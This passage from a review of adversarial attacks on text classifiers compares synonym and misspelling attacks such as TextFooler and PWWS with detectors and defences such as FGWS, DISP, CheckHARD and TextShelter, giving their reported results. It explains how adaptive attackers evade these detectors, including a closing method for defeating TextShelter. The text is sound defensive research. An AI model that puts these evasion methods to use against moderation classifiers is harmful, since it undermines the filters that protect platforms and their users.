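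Some synonym substitutions change the sentiment of the text. Among the ten sample attacks in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one, and "beautifully articulated" portrayals to "terribly jointed" ones. The classifier's new label is defensible in all three cases, so counting them as successful attacks makes the classifier look weaker than it is.

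### Success under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires much greater similarity between the original word and its substitute, and between the original and altered text. They set these limits by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. TFAdjusted also rejects any substitution that adds an error LanguageTool can find. The table shows results against BERT, with the figures for TextFooler first.

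| Texts | Meaning preserved (1–5) | Texts with new grammatical errors (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 / 4.06 | 52.8 / 0 | 85.0 / 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 / 3.94 | 61.2 / 0 | 93.2 / 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 / 4.18 | 28.3 / 0 | 86.6 / 10.6 |

TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all three datasets, so most of its success depended on changes that these rules exclude. A more thorough search recovered little of the loss. On short film reviews, a genetic algorithm under the same rules raised the success rate from 10.6% to 12.0%, but needed about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27.

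Nearly all of the fall came from the similarity rules. Removing the limit on how different two words could be raised the success rate on short reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. An attacker who already chooses close synonyms can therefore avoid LanguageTool's warnings with almost no drop in success rate. The drop may be larger for an attack with looser rules, since half of the texts produced by the original TextFooler contained new errors.

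Even TFAdjusted changed about one in ten of the correct labels on short film reviews. In one sample, changing "some clever bits" to "some clever traits" turned BERT's label from negative to positive. People shown TFAdjusted's reviews mixed with originals could tell them apart only 58.8% of the time. A dictionary lookup would not detect the substitutions, because the replacements are correctly spelled words.

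## Detecting substituted words by frequency, context and model response

Correctly spelled substitutes can still leave signs of an attack. They tend to be rare, they may not suit the sentence, and replacing one with a similar word may undo the misclassification. Unattacked texts sometimes show the same signs, so detectors that look for them produce false alarms.

### Rare words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often the original words and their substitutes occurred in a classifier's training texts. When the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues altered long film reviews, the substitutes were typically about a sixteenth as common as the originals. For PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet, they were about a twelfth as common. The gap was smaller in short reviews, where it came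 largely from substitutes that never occurred in the training texts. With those excluded, the genetic attack's substitutes were still about half as common as the originals.

Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), replaces rare words with common ones and checks how the classifier responds:

1. Pick out every word that occurs in the training texts less often than a threshold δ.
2. List similar words for each, using WordNet and the nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors.
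3. Replace the rare word with the most common word on its list, provided that word is more common than the original.
4. Classify the new text.

If X is the submitted text, y its label and X′ the text after these replacements, FGWS flags X when

P(y | X) − P(y | X′) > γ

Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of a sample of unattacked reviews. They chose δ by trying several values against a simple synonym attack.

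The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose an attacker changes "beautiful" to "beauteous" in the film review, and the classifier labels "A triumph, relentless and beauteous in its downbeat darkness" negative with 70% confidence. If δ is 10 occurrences, two words fall below it.

| Rare word | Occurrences in training | Most common similar word | Occurrences in training |
|---|---|---|---|
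| beauteous | 3 | beautiful | 900 |
| downbeat | 6 | gloomy | 60 |

FGWS replaces both words, and the classifier's confidence in "negative" falls to 20%. This 50-point drop is well above a γ of 10 points, so FGWS flags the review. But if the attacker had chosen "lovely", with 250 occurrences, FGWS would have replaced only "downbeat". Changing that to "gloomy" would barely lower the classifier's confidence in "negative", so FGWS would miss the attack.

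The table shows how FGWS performed with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, as the classifier. The last two columns give RoBERTa's accuracy on the attacked reviews before and after the replacements.

| Reviews | Attack | Attacks detected (%) | Clean reviews flagged (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | After replacements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Genetic | 81.5 | 9.3 | 47.7 | 80.6 |
| Long | PWWS | 76.4 | 9.3 | 41.0 | 75.4 |
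| Short | Genetic | 57.0 | 11.4 | 40.8 | 61.7 |
| Short | PWWS | 65.6 | 11.4 | 57.4 | 78.2 |

These false alarm rates are too high for a site with few attacks. If attackers had altered 1% of reviews, only about 8% of flags would be correct at the rates in the first row. Mozes and colleagues also tested FGWS with false alarms limited to 1% and to 5%. It detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacks on long reviews, and between 31.7% and 67.2% on short ones, depending on the limit and the attack.

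An operator could also skip flagging and send the classifier the replaced text every time. On clean long reviews, this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.0 points, depending on the classifier. On clean short reviews, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 2.9 points.

Names cause some of the false alarms, as they do for a spell checker. One unattacked review compared a film to a Tony Hawk skating video set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS changed Tony Hawk's name to "kevin pitch" and the music to "new sea music", and RoBERTa's label changed from negative to positive. FGWS also sometimes replaces a word with one that isn't a synonym, as the attacks do. In another review, it changed "wholeheartedly recommend" to "disagree recommend".

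FGWS misses substitutes that are fairly common. In a review that complained of "the same old killings", the genetic attack changed "old" to "ancient", and the predicted label became positive. "Ancient" occurred about 160 times in the training reviews, compared with about 3,000 for "old", but it was still above the frequency threshold.

FGWS is also unsuitable for misspellings, because a string like "beuatiful" has no synonyms to look up. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) left FGWS out of tests on TextBugger and DeepWordBug for this reason.

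### Words that don't fit the context

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presents DISP, which uses two BERT-based models to find and replace words that seem out of place. The discriminator reads the text and marks each word that scores higher as "altered" than as "unaltered". The estimator then hides each marked word and predicts the missing word's vector from the two words on either side. DISP inserts the word whose vector is closest to that prediction.

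The discriminator learned from texts with random changes to letters and whole words. To test it, Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered copies of each review and used one that changed BERT's label, if any did. The word changes were cruder than a real synonym attack. A "random word" change could substitute any word, such as "aggrandize" for "best", and a "similar word" change substituted one of the ten words with the nearest vectors, such as "way" for "best".

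The table compares DISP with an ordinary spelling corrector on short film reviews. Each cell gives the percentage of altered words that the method flagged, then the percentage of flagged words that had been altered.

| Change | Spelling corrector | DISP |
|---|---|---|
| Added letter | 93.7 / 50.9 | 88.7 / 97.3 |
| Missing letter | 80.9 / 47.0 | 87.6 / 90.7 |
| Swapped letters | 91.5 / 50.4 | 86.8 / 95.5 |
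| Random word | 17.3 / 16.1 | 65.0 / 84.1 |
| Similar word | 16.2 / 14.8 | 55.2 / 48.3 |

The corrector found slightly more of the added and swapped letters, but about half the words it changed were ones the attack had not altered. It found few substituted words. DISP found just over half of the similar-word substitutions, but about half of the words it flagged in those reviews were flagged wrongly.

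The next table gives BERT's accuracy in percent on short reviews, then on long ones.

| Change | No defence | Spelling corrector | DISP | Corrector, then DISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 / 94.3 | 91.7 / 91.9 | 92.3 / 93.8 | 92.0 / 94.0 |
| Added letter | 65.0 / 85.9 | 90.8 / 88.3 | 82.8 / 93.1 | 91.3 / 93.2 |
| Missing letter | 65.4 / 86.0 | 81.9 / 87.9 | 82.8 / 93.0 | 86.8 / 87.7 |
| Swapped letters | 67.7 / 85.7 | 88.4 / 88.3 | 83.0 / 93.0 | 90.6 / 93.1 |
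| Random word | 53.9 / 84.7 | 59.9 / 87.0 | 77.7 / 92.8 | 77.8 / 87.6 |
| Similar word | 65.6 / 86.2 | 70.0 / 87.5 | 77.8 / 93.5 | 78.5 / 92.9 |

On short reviews, the corrector recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to added letters, while DISP recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when words were replaced with similar ones. Using both gave the best results on short reviews. On long reviews, adding the corrector sometimes made DISP worse, because the corrector changed too many words the attack had not altered.

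Most of the remaining errors on short reviews come from altered words that the discriminator misses. When Zhou and colleagues replaced every word the discriminator marked with the true original, accuracy under the similar-word attack rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%. The estimator also makes mistakes, mainly when the context gives little help. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", it replaced the misspelling with "that", which removed the opinion.

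On long reviews, DISP found only 20.6% of the similar-word substitutions, yet it brought accuracy back almost to its level on the unaltered reviews. BERT may have misclassified the altered reviews by only a small margin, so that changing almost any word could restore the right label.

Mozes and colleagues compared DISP with FGWS on four combinations of attack and review length. DISP detected between 57.2% and 70.4% of attacks, with slightly higher false alarm rates than FGWS. FGWS detected more attacks in three cases and matched DISP in the fourth, so counting words worked at least as well as a BERT model trained to recognise changes. DISP has the advantage of also handling misspellings.

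A newer detector, *RTD-Guard* (2026), uses replaced token detection, in which a language model learns to identify words that another model has inserted into a text. Its tests cover four word-level attacks, including TextFooler and TFAdjusted. They exclude misspellings on the grounds that spell checkers often filter them easily, but Charmer's success against the word recogniser and RobEn suggests that this assumption is too optimistic.

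### Labels that change too easily

Attacks usually stop once the classifier's label changes, so one more small edit may restore the original label. CheckHARD, a detector by Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues (2022), tests for this by replacing one word at a time. It needs only the classifier's labels, not its scores.

In their example, PWWS changed "A warm, funny, engaging film" to "A warm, laughable, charter film", which the classifier labelled negative. Replacing "charter" with similar words often made the label positive again, but replacing "film", which the attack had not changed, never did.

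For each word, CheckHARD borrows the replacement method of a known attack, such as PWWS, and classifies each version of the text that meets that attack's limits. It then calculates

R = versions with a different label ÷ all versions tried for that word

and flags the text if R exceeds a threshold λ for any word. To take invented numbers, suppose "charter" has eight replacements and six of them change the label, so R is 0.75. "Film" has ten replacements and none changes the label, so R is 0. With λ at 0.5, "charter" is enough to flag the text. Nguyen-Son and colleagues choose λ using a separate set of attacked and unattacked texts.

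An unattacked review can also be close to the point where its label would change. Nguyen-Son and colleagues note that texts the classifier gets wrong without any attack respond in the same way, so a mixed or unclear review may cause a false alarm. An attacker could avoid detection by continuing to alter the text until the classifier was confident in the wrong label, since changing a single word would then be less likely to reverse it.

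The table compares how well CheckHARD and FGWS protect a convolutional network (CNN) on short film reviews. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks detected, then the false alarm rate.

| Attack | FGWS | CheckHARD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 17.5 / 10.2 | 75.3 / 14.9 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 22.6 / 11.3 | 68.4 / 12.9 |
| TextBugger | 37.6 / 11.0 | 85.4 / 12.5 |
| TextFooler | 43.2 / 11.0 | 88.3 / 11.9 |
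| BAE | 22.0 / 11.1 | 80.2 / 12.1 |
| PWWS | 68.5 / 11.1 | 89.2 / 12.5 |

Only the last three attacks rely entirely on substituted words. FGWS did best against PWWS, which ignores context and often picks rare synonyms. Among the word attacks, it did worst against BAE, which uses a language model to find substitutes that fit the sentence.

CheckHARD had two advantages in this test. It took its replacements from the same attack that had altered the texts, and a real defender may not know which attack was used. It also used labels from a second classifier, RoBERTa. The attacks had targeted only the CNN, and RoBERTa was far more accurate on clean reviews, at 95.3% compared with the CNN's 81.9%.

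Both advantages raised CheckHARD's scores. Against PWWS, FGWS had an F1 score of 76.3%. CheckHARD scored 77.2% without RoBERTa, but only between 66.7% and 73.1% when it also took its replacements from a different attack. Adding RoBERTa raised those scores to between 79.8% and 83.6%.

CheckHARD can also correct a label by taking a vote among the versions that received a different label. With RoBERTa as the assisting model, this raised the CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 4.5% to 95.6%, about the same as RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text. An operator with enough compute to run RoBERTa many times per review might do better to use it as the classifier. When RoBERTa was the target and XLNet was the assisting model, correction raised accuracy under attack from 15.0% to 89.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 89.0%.

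With RoBERTa, CheckHARD took 0.7 seconds for a short review and 11 seconds for a long one, while FGWS took less than 0.1 seconds for either. Checking only 3% of the words in long reviews made CheckHARD about 39 times as fast, and its F1 score was still slightly higher than FGWS's. CheckHARD was also much better at showing a human reviewer which words to check. In long reviews that PWWS had altered, the word CheckHARD ranked most suspicious was a substitute 79.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for FGWS.

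Other detectors measure the classifier's response differently. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) describes WDR, which measures how much each word affects the classifier's scores and trains a second classifier to recognise the pattern that attacks produce. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) compares the probabilities that two models give each label, and flags a text if the probabilities differ by more than a threshold. In one case, both models wrongly gave a negative label to "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile", but their probabilities differed enough to reveal the attack.

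Two detectors hide the words that matter most to the classifier. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses gradients to find those words and a language model to fill the gaps. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) measures how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves when the words are hidden. The representation moved about twice as far for attacked texts as for clean ones. GPS detected attacks with an accuracy above 85%, and hiding only five words gave nearly its full performance. Its way of choosing which words to hide suited word substitutions better than misspellings.

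### Layered defences

An attacker can combine look-alike letters, misspellings and synonyms in one text, so a defence may need a separate step for each. TextShelter, by Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TextShelter*, rewrites every text in three steps before classifying it:

1. It replaces look-alike characters with the ordinary letters they resemble.
2. It corrects misspellings with a semi-character network that also uses ELMo word vectors, similar to a version in NeuSpell.
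3. It translates the text into Chinese and back into English.

TextShelter builds its list of look-alikes by shrinking the image of each character to a three-by-three pixel grid and comparing it with images of English letters. This step leaves digits and common punctuation unchanged, so a word like "cl0sed" goes on to the spelling corrector. Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer already handled look-alike characters in 2022, although Chang and colleagues call TextShelter the first defence designed for them.

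The translation step is meant to undo synonym substitutions. A translation system tends to produce common words and phrases that suit the context, so it may turn a rare substitute back into a more usual word. Like FGWS and DISP, the step relies on frequency and context, but it does so without having to identify suspicious words. It comes last because translation systems handle misspellings poorly.

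Chang and colleagues attacked texts with DeepWordBug, with PWWS, and with a mixture of the two. They added look-alike characters to DeepWordBug's usual edits. The table shows an LSTM's accuracy in percent. The word recogniser is by Pruthi and colleagues.

| Texts | Attack | No defence | Word recogniser | DISP | Adversarial training | TextShelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reviews | Character | 56.3 | 70.8 | 52.3 | 59.6 | 83.2 |
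| | Word | 5.9 | 33.0 | 38.7 | 53.7 | 76.6 |
| | Mixed | 12.6 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 59.4 | 73.5 |
| Short reviews | Character | 48.2 | 52.3 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 73.3 |
| | Word | 43.5 | 47.5 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| | Mixed | 39.7 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 56.7 | 75.2 |
| AG's News | Character | 24.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 54.2 | 82.7 |
| | Word | 21.3 | 45.3 | 30.9 | 48.6 | 54.6 |
| | Mixed | 29.5 | 50.3 | 32.5 | 56.9 | 57.8 |

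TextShelter did best in every row, but the size of its lead depended on the texts. It was much stronger than the other defences on film reviews. On AG's News, it barely beat the word recogniser and DISP against character attacks, and barely beat adversarial training against mixed attacks.

The word recogniser also helped against word substitutions, although it corrects only spelling. PWWS often inserts rare words, and the recogniser may have replaced some that were outside its vocabulary.

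Chang and colleagues also tried each layer separately and in combination on the short reviews with the mixed attack.

| Layers | Accuracy on clean text (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 39.7 |
| Look-alikes | 83.2 | 40.1 |
| Spelling | 80.5 | 49.9 |
| Translation | 84.0 | 59.4 |
| Look-alikes and spelling | 80.5 | 50.1 |
| Look-alikes and translation | 84.0 | 60.7 |
| Spelling and translation | 81.7 | 73.4 |
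| All three | 81.7 | 75.2 |

Translation contributed the most. Alone, spelling correction added 10 points and translation added 20, but together they added 34, probably because the translation system worked better on correctly spelled text. Restoring look-alikes added only two points to the other layers, but it did not reduce performance on clean text.

The full system lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points here and by 2.8 points, from 90.4% to 87.6%, on AG's News with a different classifier. Translating through Italian instead of Chinese reduced the AG's News loss to 0.9 points and slightly improved accuracy under attack, while Japanese was worse on both measures. Italian is more closely related to English, so less of the original wording may change in translation.

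TextShelter was less successful with BERT. Under the mixed attack on long reviews, BERT's accuracy with TextShelter was 50.9%, about the same as guessing. This was still higher than the 30.5% achieved with the better combination of the word recogniser and DISP.

Processing takes up to two seconds for a typical text and five for a very long one. A moderator could wait that long, but a busy message filter would need many machines.

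Some other layered systems try to detect an attack before changing the text. *TextShield* (2023) uses saliency, a measure of how strongly each word affects the classifier's output, to detect attacked texts and then correct them. *Large Language Model Text Adversarial Defense Method Based on Disturbance Detection* (2025) uses a fine-tuned language model to repair the changes it detects. Chang and colleagues cite an average improvement of 66.8% over no defence, but consider the method expensive. Dang and Ma, in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, work on the vector for the whole sentence instead of its words. Their system learns what the vectors of clean sentences look like. It aims to resist attacks without losing accuracy on clean text.

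### Attacks that know about the detector

Most of these results come from attacks on an undefended classifier. Nguyen-Son and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on short film reviews, in which PWWS attacked the CNN and its defence together. In the earlier test, which used texts altered to fool the CNN alone, label correction gave an accuracy of 65.5% with FGWS and 95.6% with CheckHARD. In the adaptive test, accuracy fell to 15.2% with FGWS and 37.0% with CheckHARD, so the attacker could defeat even the stronger defence on most reviews.

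*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) likewise found that FGWS had little effect once the attacker could search against it, and suggests that such an attacker would use common words. This seems to conflict with an early experiment by Mozes and colleagues, in which attacks became much weaker when every substitute had to be as common as the original. But an attacker doesn't have to follow that rule, because a substitute can be much rarer than the original, as the "ancient" example showed, and still be common enough for FGWS not to replace it.

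The defence in *Randomized Substitution and Vote* replaces random words with synonyms in several copies of a text and chooses the label by vote. It remained effective in the same adaptive test. The randomness makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change has helped, although the attacker could average out some of it by submitting each altered text several times.

Newer work also attacks the detectors. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a word-level attack on detection models and leaves attacks on randomised detectors for future work. The evaluation of *RTD-Guard* uses four published attacks designed to fool classifiers, not detectors.

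Chang and colleagues believe that TextShelter covers every possible kind of change, but they didn't run an adaptive attack on it. They tested it on texts altered to fool undefended classifiers, and between 0.6% and 22.1% of those attacks succeeded. An attacker with access to TextShelter could do better by running each candidate synonym through the whole pipeline and keeping only those that still change the label after translation into Chinese and back.
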